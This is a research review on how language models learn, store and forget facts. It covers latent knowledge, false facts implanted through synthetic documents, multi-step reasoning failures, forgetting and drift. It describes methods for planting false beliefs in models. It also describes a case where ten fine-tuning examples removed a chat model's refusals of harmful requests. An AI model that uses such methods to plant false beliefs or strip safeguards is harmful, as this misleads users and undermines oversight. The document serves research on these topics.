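Models also learn a fact more slowly if they give it a low probability at the start. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their codes, such as "ataxia" and HP:0001251. Before training, they sampled 50 answers from the model for each term and counted the code as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right.

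The model learned codes with latent knowledge after an average of 2.9 passes through the data, and the others after 11.4. After 20 passes, it had learned 98.4% of the first group and 69.7% of the second. Latent knowledge still made learning about 2.7 times as fast after the researchers accounted for how often the terms and codes appear in medical sources. Codes the model got right in at least 10% of the samples took 1.0 pass, compared with 3.4 for the other codes with latent knowledge.

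The equation suggests why. An answer that appears once in 50 samples has a probability of around 2%, so its log odds need to rise much less than those of an answer the model almost never gives. The result therefore shows that partial knowledge of a fact helps a model learn that fact, but it is weaker evidence on whether knowing related facts helps.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on the codes for 400 genetics terms and tested it on 400 others. Of the test terms it initially got wrong, it got 5.8% right at some point, more often when it had latent knowledge of them. The codes are arbitrary, so learning one can't reveal another. Training probably helped the model retrieve codes it had already partly stored.

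### How deeply can a model believe an implanted fact?

A model's ability to repeat a fact is weak evidence that it believes the fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, and tested how closely they resembled ordinary knowledge. The facts fell into four groups: events after the model's training data ended, false versions of earlier events, subtle technical errors, and egregious errors such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

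The study compared three methods of getting a model to accept a false fact. The first gave the model the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts. The second, AlphaEdit, edited the model's weights directly to link a subject to a new object. The third fine-tuned the model on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the false fact were true.

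| Method | Used in related tasks | Survives a challenge | Resembles true facts inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes, except for egregious errors | Often not | On a standard probe only |
| Direct editing | Rarely | No | Poorly |
| Synthetic documents | Yes, except for egregious errors | Mostly | On a standard probe; the most plausible facts also on a stricter one |

One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how generally the model applied it, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test how well the belief held up, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. In another test, a second model argued against the fact for four turns. The warning only slightly weakened beliefs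 from synthetic documents but greatly weakened those from prompts. Longer reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken document-based beliefs in Qwen3-32B.

For the internal test, the researchers trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements. After the model was prompted or trained on documents, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. The researchers then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and built a stricter probe for it. They trained this probe to separate true from false on these and 20 other facts, always leaving out the one they tested. It identified most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

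The success with later events is the least impressive, because the researchers chose surprising true events and the original model already tended to favour the false versions. Conversely, the model does not necessarily disbelieve a fact that the probe flags. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that wording.

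The plausibility of a false fact, measured as the probability that the original model gave the false answer, accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but rejected it when asked to find errors in a text, so a yes-or-no verdict on whether this model "believes" the law would be misleading.

A model typically had to be trained on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, before it began to favour a false fact. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, paraphrases of one description worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for indirect ones. Making the people and institutions in the documents seem more or less credible had little effect.

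Training on synthetic documents also produced something like priming on a larger scale. Models trained without the web pages brought up the implanted fact when answering distantly related questions. Adding the web pages reduced this effect, and starting every synthetic document with a special marker that the model was not trained to predict reduced it further.

### Why a memorised fact may be useless for reasoning

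A model that can recite a fact perfectly may still fail to combine it with another. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts that the models had rarely known beforehand. For example, one fact linked the embryo to the gene IGFBP3, and another linked IGFBP3 to the drug mecasermin. The model then had to name the drug that targets genes active in the embryo.

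Their explanation is that fine-tuning stores the first fact where direct recall can use it, often in very early or very late layers, while multi-step reasoning depends mostly on the middle layers. To test this, they copied the hidden state at the word "embryo" from one layer to another while the model processed the same question. This self-patching adds no information, because it only moves what the model has already computed. The table shows accuracy on the biomedical facts for four of the models.

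| Model | Direct recall | Two-step question | Two-step question after moving the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% |

Across all six models and both subjects, moving the state made two-step accuracy 2.2 to 6.2 times as high. The last column is an upper limit, because the researchers used the layers that turned out to work best. But the gains were larger than those from asking the model to reason in writing or disturbing its hidden states in other ways, so lucky disturbances are unlikely to explain them. The models still missed about half or more of the two-step questions after the move, so the location of the fact is only part of the problem.

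Models did much better, scoring 77 to 98%, when they had to find an item that two facts shared. In those questions, the final answer was one the model had already memorised.

Detailed maps for two facts suggest why some facts remain unusable. As soon as the model had memorised a fact, moving the hidden state between certain layers produced the right answer, and more pairs of layers worked as training continued. For one fact, this spread until the model could answer without this intervention, but for the other it stopped before that point. This may be because, according to the equation, the error is close to zero once the model recites a fact correctly, so training no longer pushes the fact into other layers.

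Dai and colleagues therefore added a training objective that makes the hidden state in a middle layer resemble the one in a later layer. Two-step accuracy improved in all four models they tested and nearly doubled in Qwen2.5, with no loss of recall.

These failures seem to conflict with the success of synthetic documents, but the documents' greater variety is one likely reason for the difference. A model soon stops making errors on a repeated question, while thousands of different documents keep testing it on the fact in new settings. The cake experiments also used a much larger model, which could write out its reasoning, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

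### Why it matters when a text arrives

The same text can help a model at one stage of training and harm it at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a small network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds. At first, training on "dog" helps it learn about "sparrow", because both are animals. Later, the remaining error on "dog" concerns what makes it a mammal, and correcting that error changes shared weights in a way that makes the network worse at "sparrow".

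The researchers confirmed the reversal by retraining the network without "dog". They also tried leaving out examples for only a short period, which had the most effect when the researchers' measure of influence peaked.

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers an explanation for why such stages occur. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, measures how tightly the data constrain a network's weights. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) defines λ using the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the trained network's. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ.

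If the data fix all d weights, the coefficient λ is d/2. But if a network has two weights, u and v, and the loss is (u + v)², only their sum matters, so u can rise and v fall by the same amount without changing the loss. The data then constrain one direction instead of two, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1. A low λ indicates a simple solution that many weight settings can produce.

In the theory, an ideal Bayesian learner with n examples prefers the solution with the lower value of approximately nL + λ log n, where L is the average loss. The invented numbers below show how the preference can switch from one solution to the other.

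| Solution | L | λ | Value at n = 1,000 | Value at n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.50 | 10 | 569 | 1,076 |
| Detailed | 0.45 | 20 | 588 | 1,052 |

The learner prefers the simple solution at 1,000 examples and the detailed one at 2,000. Lee and colleagues measure influence by how the losses on two texts vary together across nearby weight settings. If a share π of those settings belongs to the new solution, the switch adds

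π(1 − π) dᵢ dⱼ

to this covariance, where dᵢ and dⱼ are the differences in loss between the two solutions on each text. The added term is largest when π is one half, and for texts on which the solutions disagree most. It is negative if the new solution improves one text and worsens the other. However, the theory describes Bayesian learning, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its link to gradient descent is still unproven.

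The coefficient is also hard to estimate in large models. Ji and colleagues note that the usual method samples weight settings so far from the trained ones that the model's predictions change. They sampled a narrower range and studied how Pythia-1B learned to match brackets over 154 saved stages of training. For each of the model's 144 components, they compared the geometry around its weights with the effect of intervening on it.

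Changes in a simpler measure, the average steepness of the loss, correlated with changes in the components' effects (median 0.51), but mostly because both followed a trend across the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the coefficient, did not track the growth of a component that was already part of the bracket-matching mechanism. These measurements are therefore better for detecting that a model is changing than for identifying the mechanism responsible.

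Lee and colleagues found that the influence of training examples on one another also changes as Pythia language models train. At first, training on opening brackets helped the models learn closing brackets, and vice versa, but this effect soon reversed. Repeated text patterns began to influence one another more after about 128 training steps, and this influence peaked around step 30,000 and then fell. This roughly matches earlier findings on when Pythia's induction heads form and later weaken. In a small language model, giving repeated patterns more weight sped up the development of these heads much more when done just as they began to form than when done earlier.

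## What survives of earlier knowledge when training moves on?

A network that trains on new material often gets worse at what it learned before. Researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and they usually measure it by accuracy on the old task. But accuracy can fall either because the network has lost the information or because it still holds the information but fails to express it, which is called spurious forgetting. In representational drift, by contrast, the answers stay right while the hidden states behind them change.

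| Condition | Answers on old material | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Erased knowledge | Wrong | Probes and brief retraining on other old items fail to recover the answers, and relearning takes about as long as learning from scratch |
| Stored but not expressed | Wrong | Brief retraining on other old items, or undoing a small part of the weight change, restores the answers |
| Representational drift | Right | Hidden states for a fixed set of inputs move further and further from where they were |

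The test for erasure is never conclusive, because another method might still recover what the first one missed.

### Knowledge that comes back

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) begin *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* with a safety example in which Llama-2-7B-Chat at first resisted every harmful request in a standard test. After fine-tuning on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity, it resisted none. After ten further examples, in which it refused harmful requests, it resisted about 99%. This is weak evidence that the earlier knowledge was still stored, since ten examples might be enough to teach a simple habit like refusal from scratch.

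Their experiment with invented biographies is more convincing. The researchers trained a new model on biographies of 100,000 people, then on questions about those people, and then on questions about 20,000 other people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then took saved copies of the model, briefly retrained them on half of the old people and tested them on the other half. One person's birthday gives no information about another's, so any success had to come from what the model had already learned. Accuracy in this recovery test was close to 100% after the first 150 steps and 96% at the end of training.

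Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to the task. In the first 150 steps, the weights changed mostly in the same directions as when the model first learned to answer questions, which suggests that these steps undid that training. Freezing the lowest layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, still far below the 96% found in the recovery test. Other methods that stored no old data reached 22% at most.

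### How new facts can hide old ones

In that experiment, accuracy without retraining recovered only to about 20%. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case where accuracy recovered much more without any old data. They trained a transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers to each question, such as the cities people might come from, so that A used one half and B the other. Then they trained the model on 500 new people.

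When the new answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly. When they came only from B's half, recall of A collapsed to 12%, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. Even at the lowest point, the model ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half for 86% of A's facts, so most of the errors came from the model preferring answers in B's half.

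Palit and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a very small network. Each fact i links a key, which stands for the question, to a value, the answer. The key is

k(i) = √α μ + √(1−α) e(i)

where μ is a direction that all keys share, e(i) is specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In a real model, the shared part might come from wording such as "The hometown of … is". One matrix turns the key into a hidden state, h(i) = W₁k(i). A normalising step rescales this state to a fixed length, and a second matrix gives each possible answer a score.

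As in the earlier sketch of training in a single layer, learning a new fact moves the hidden states of old facts in proportion to the overlap between the keys. Here that overlap is about α, because the specific parts of different keys are almost perpendicular. For every old fact a,

rate of change of h(a) ≈ −α × (average error of the new facts)

All the old hidden states therefore move together. They move quickly at first because the errors point in the same direction. The model spreads its guesses over both halves of the answers, while every new answer lies in one half.

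Suppose that when asked about an old fact, the model gives the correct answer, Boston, a score of 6, Denver a score of 3, and Leeds, which belongs to the other half of the answers, a score of 2. If the common shift adds 5 to every answer in that other half, Leeds rises to 7 and the model answers incorrectly. Boston still scores higher than Denver, so the model will answer correctly again if the shift goes away.

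Normalisation makes it go away. Let s be the size of the common shift and σ the size of the part of a hidden state that is specific to its fact. Since the total length is fixed, a larger shift leaves less room for the specific part. When s is three times σ, the specific part shrinks to 32% of its former size. Early in training, this helps with the new facts, because their specific parts point to wrong answers, so training increases the shift. Once the model has learned the new facts, their specific parts point to the right answers and the shift drowns them out, so training reduces it. In symbols,

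ds/dt = α√d · σ(σg − sm) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

where d is the number of dimensions. The term g measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and m measures the same for the specific parts. The sign of σg − sm decides whether the shift grows. With σ = 1, s = 0 and g = 2, it is 2, and the shift starts to grow. Soon the model's predictions all lie in the right half and g falls to about zero. If s is then 3 and m is −1, the bracket is 3 and the shift keeps growing. When m rises to 1, the bracket becomes −3 and the shift retreats.

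Recovery takes time because the network learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns each individual fact. The error the new facts share enters every hidden state with weight α, while a fact's own error enters its state with weight 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. In the simulations, α was 0.5 and n was 128, so the shared error had 64 times the weight.

Small changes specific to each old fact also build up, and nothing in the equations pulls them back. They cause the final erosion.

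| Ingredient | Role | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Keys with a shared part | Passes the shift on to old facts | Gradual forgetting only |
| New answers concentrated in one region | Makes the errors of the new facts agree | Gradual forgetting only |
| Normalisation | Withdraws the shift | Collapse without recovery |

### Removing the shift from trained models

If the theory is right, subtracting the common shift should restore recall of the old facts. Palit and colleagues did this in their transformer by subtracting the average change in the answer scores of A's facts. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. In a version of the transformer with feed-forward blocks, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%.

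They also changed the learning rate and the batch size. The lowest point came between step 34 and step 100, depending on these settings, but the model always knew 36 to 44% of the new facts by then. This supports the claim that learning the new facts ends the collapse. With 125 new people instead of 500, however, the model knew 89% of the new facts at the lowest point, so the percentage is not a universal threshold.

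A pretrained language model is a harder test, since nobody designed its keys. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B either on invented people or on real products and their manufacturers. They tracked 422 facts, 87% of which the model recalled before fine-tuning. They then removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. The table gives recall in per cent, before and after this edit.

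| New facts | Step | Old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 → 77 | 3 → 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 → 70 | 90 → 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 → 88 | 46 → 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 → 79 | 100 → 66 |

Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model lose many of its new facts, but it seems to have done more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. When edited and unedited models each knew 34% of the product facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited model 73%. When each knew 66%, the gap was smaller, with the edited model recalling 79% and the unedited model 72%.

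Without the edit, recall recovered only after training on invented people. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's name, such as a car model, gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful and training never withdraws it. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of facts also differ in other ways and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

Old facts still erode when the collapse is prevented. When the researchers blocked the shared direction throughout training in the small network, recall of the old facts never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45%, compared with 51% without the block. Mixing 16 of the 128 old facts into the training data raised the low point in recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

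### Fast suppression and slow loss

Further training may also use data that contains nothing new. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this case with an artificial grammar in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. Each symbol in the grammar expands into two symbols on the level below, and four rounds of expansion produce a text of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions. The researchers trained a transformer on the full grammar, then removed half of the expansions and continued training on texts that used only the rest.

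The model soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, whose share fell from half to almost zero. To find out whether it still understood them, the researchers replaced an expansion in the context with a deleted synonym and compared the hidden states that predict the last token. The states stayed nearly identical after the model stopped using the deleted expansions, and began to differ only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the model could also correctly predict what followed a deleted expansion.

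The learning rate, η, affected the two processes differently. The optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by roughly η per step. If successive changes point the same way, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their signs vary at random, they partly cancel, and the distance is about η√t. To cover a distance D therefore takes

t ≈ D/η for consistent changes, and t ≈ (D/η)² for random ones

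Suppression followed the first rule, and the loss of the underlying representations followed the second. A learning rate ten times lower would therefore delay suppression tenfold and the loss of representations a hundredfold.

Other tests suggest that random changes cause the slow loss. Luo and colleagues altered the training objective so that it no longer pushed down tokens that were already very unlikely. Suppression levelled off, but the representations decayed on the same schedule. Pulling the weights towards their original values delayed or prevented the decay without affecting the suppression.

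When the researchers retrained the model on the full grammar before the representations had decayed, it relearned the deleted rules on the upper three levels faster than a fresh network learned them. Most of this advantage was gone after the decay. But relearning began to slow earlier, while a probe could still decode the deleted rules almost perfectly, because the model had more and more suppression to undo. Relearning time can overstate how much a network has lost. Prompting can also overstate the loss, since the model rarely produced deleted expansions even when its context was full of them.

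Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model of 34 million weights trained on mixed English and French text. When they continued training on English alone, French almost vanished from the model's output well before step 100. Only after about step 100 did its hidden states for French sentences start to resemble those for the same words in random order. Until then, retraining on both languages restored its French almost at once. From about step 1,000, relearning French took nearly as long as it did for a model trained only on English. An English and Turkish pair gave similar results, but the gap between the two processes was much narrower than in the grammar. The evidence for the two learning-rate rules comes from the grammar alone.

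### Comparing the two accounts

In both accounts, a network stops expressing old knowledge long before losing it. The fast loss reverses in only one of them because the training data differ. In the experiments with new people, the shift starts to interfere with the new facts, so training removes it. When a model trains on texts from a reduced grammar, using a deleted rule never improves its predictions, so the suppression stays.

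The accounts also differ on what causes the slow loss. Palit and colleagues attribute it to errors on individual new facts, and their equations leave out random variation between batches, which Luo and colleagues consider the cause. Both causes could operate at once, but measuring how the loss depends on the learning rate would help to separate them. If errors on individual new facts dominate, a learning rate ten times lower should delay the loss about tenfold. If random variation dominates, the delay should be about a hundredfold.

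Luo and colleagues replaced one level of their grammar with new rules. The model's predictions got worse, then improved in stages as it learned the new grammar. But they tested the model only on the new grammar, so the experiment doesn't show whether it had lost the old rules or merely stopped using them.

### When hidden states move but answers do not

The term "representational drift" comes from neuroscience. In the mouse hippocampus, for example, individual neurons' responses to a familiar place change over days and weeks while behaviour stays the same. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines drift as a change in how a network represents a task while its performance on that task stays the same. The change must also be cumulative, which excludes fluctuations around a fixed state. By this definition, the decay of the deleted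 grammar rules is forgetting rather than drift, although that study's title uses the word "drift".

How much a network's hidden states drift depends on the method used to protect old knowledge. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained image classifiers on a sequence of tasks and tracked their hidden states for a fixed set of images from the first task.

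| Method | What it holds steady | Hidden states for the first task | Learning of new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | Performance on stored old examples | Drift steadily | Good |
| Learning without forgetting | The network's earlier outputs | Drift at an intermediate rate | Continues |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Weights important for old tasks | Almost frozen | Poor |

Replay also gave the best retention. In a recurrent network that learned 18 cognitive tasks with replay, accuracy on earlier tasks was almost always at least 95%, but the correlation between a task's early and late hidden-state trajectories fell to 0.59. Replay lets hidden states change while accuracy stays high because later parts of the network can keep adjusting to changes in earlier parts.

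Si and Qin then added a penalty to replay to keep the first task's hidden states from drifting. The stronger the penalty, the less the hidden states drifted and the worse the network learned new tasks, while accuracy on the first task hardly changed. Suppressing drift can therefore hinder learning, presumably because old and new tasks share weights, and fixing the first task's hidden states rules out many changes to those weights that would help with new tasks. The result doesn't show that drift itself helps. It is equally consistent with the view of van der Veldt and colleagues that drift is a by-product of balancing new learning against old knowledge.

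Drift also complicates measurement. A probe fitted before further training may stop working even though the network has forgotten nothing.

### A separate place for new knowledge

If new learning disturbs old knowledge because both share the same weights, one remedy is to store the new knowledge elsewhere. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with a built-in memory table of 320 million rows. The model uses the last two or three tokens it has read to look up rows in the table. An input that uses none of the changed rows gives exactly the same result as before.

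The model learned to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, including Northern Sami, Navajo and Amharic. Wu compared training only the table with two uses of LoRA, which adds a product of two thin matrices to each selected weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices. One version kept training the same LoRA matrices, and the other merged them into the model after each language and started new ones. The results table shows how far hidden states moved, relative to their original size, and how much the loss on earlier languages rose as the model learned later ones.

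| Where the updates go | Drift on mathematics | Drift on code | Drift on earlier languages | Rise in loss on earlier languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table | 26% | 15% | 39% | 0.305 |
| One shared LoRA | 97% | 39% | 38% | 0.300 |
| New LoRA for each language | 64% | 35% | 30% | 0.157 |

Changing the table disturbed general material least. Drift on mathematics reached 25% after the first language and then hardly grew, because later changes largely cancelled earlier ones. But the languages interfered with one another because they shared some rows of the table. The model also learned the harder languages less well. Merging a new LoRA each time preserved earlier languages best.

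Wu recommends writing new knowledge only into the table. The drift figures alone don't justify this advice, because hidden states can drift without performance getting worse. The shared LoRA moved the hidden states for mathematics furthest, yet it lowered the loss on mathematics, although it raised the loss on code. The comparison was also uneven, since training on each language adjusted about 16 million numbers in the table, compared with 2.8 billion in a set of LoRA matrices. The table may therefore have caused less disturbance partly because it learned less. All the results come from a single training run. The best-supported finding is that forgetting of a language correlated with drift on that language's own inputs (a rank correlation of 0.85) and not with drift on general material.

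### Does learning from its own answers protect a model?

The training method may matter as much as where the changes go. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers from another source. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the current model, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call this self-generated data on-policy.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science questions and tool use, mainly with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained dozens of versions with different settings. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

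Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the original model. Suppose a model gives two acceptable answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong answer the remaining 0.2. Reinforcement learning can discard the wrong answer and rescale the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. Supervised examples might instead always use the second answer and push its probability to 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ q log(q / p), measures how far the new probabilities q are from the old probabilities p. It is 0.22 for the rescaled answers and 1.61 for the supervised ones. They proved that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning reaches the correct solution with the smallest divergence.

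A similar divergence, measured only on the new task and with p and q exchanged, predicted forgetting well. In a small image classifier it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change accounted for 34 to 58%. In the language models it accounted for 71%. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the classifier on supervised labels chosen to minimise this divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. On-policy data is therefore only one way to keep a model close to the original.

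In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training, in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. They attribute this to on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the model as it trains. Supervised training on correct answers from the original model still caused forgetting, but having the current model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting in supervised training, though the models then learned the target task less well, even with more passes.

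However, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ in more than the source of their data. To isolate the effect of the source, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained a small student model to match the token probabilities of a larger teacher. They used texts generated by either the student (on-policy) or the teacher (off-policy) and kept everything else the same. The best accuracy on the new tasks was 72% with the student's texts and 73% with the teacher's.

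The learning rate made a much bigger difference to forgetting. At the lower rate, average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of where the texts came from. With one of the two training objectives, the lower rate barely reduced accuracy on the new tasks, unlike in Chen and colleagues' supervised training. On-policy texts did help students solve harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle.

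This result counts against the claim that on-policy data by itself protects a model from forgetting, but it is compatible with the link between forgetting and divergence. Both kinds of student learned to match the same teacher, so they probably ended up about equally far from the original model. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning often train a model toward different answers, so they can move it very different distances. A poorly chosen learning rate also cannot easily explain the advantage that Shenfeld and colleagues found, because they compared each method's best results over many settings.

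Falling test scores don't show whether the abilities of Piskorz and colleagues' student models were erased or only hidden. Some of the loss may be recoverable, since the models trained for only 150 steps and a higher learning rate deepened the reversible collapse in Palit and colleagues' experiments. A recovery test like the one for the invented biographies could show how much can be recovered.
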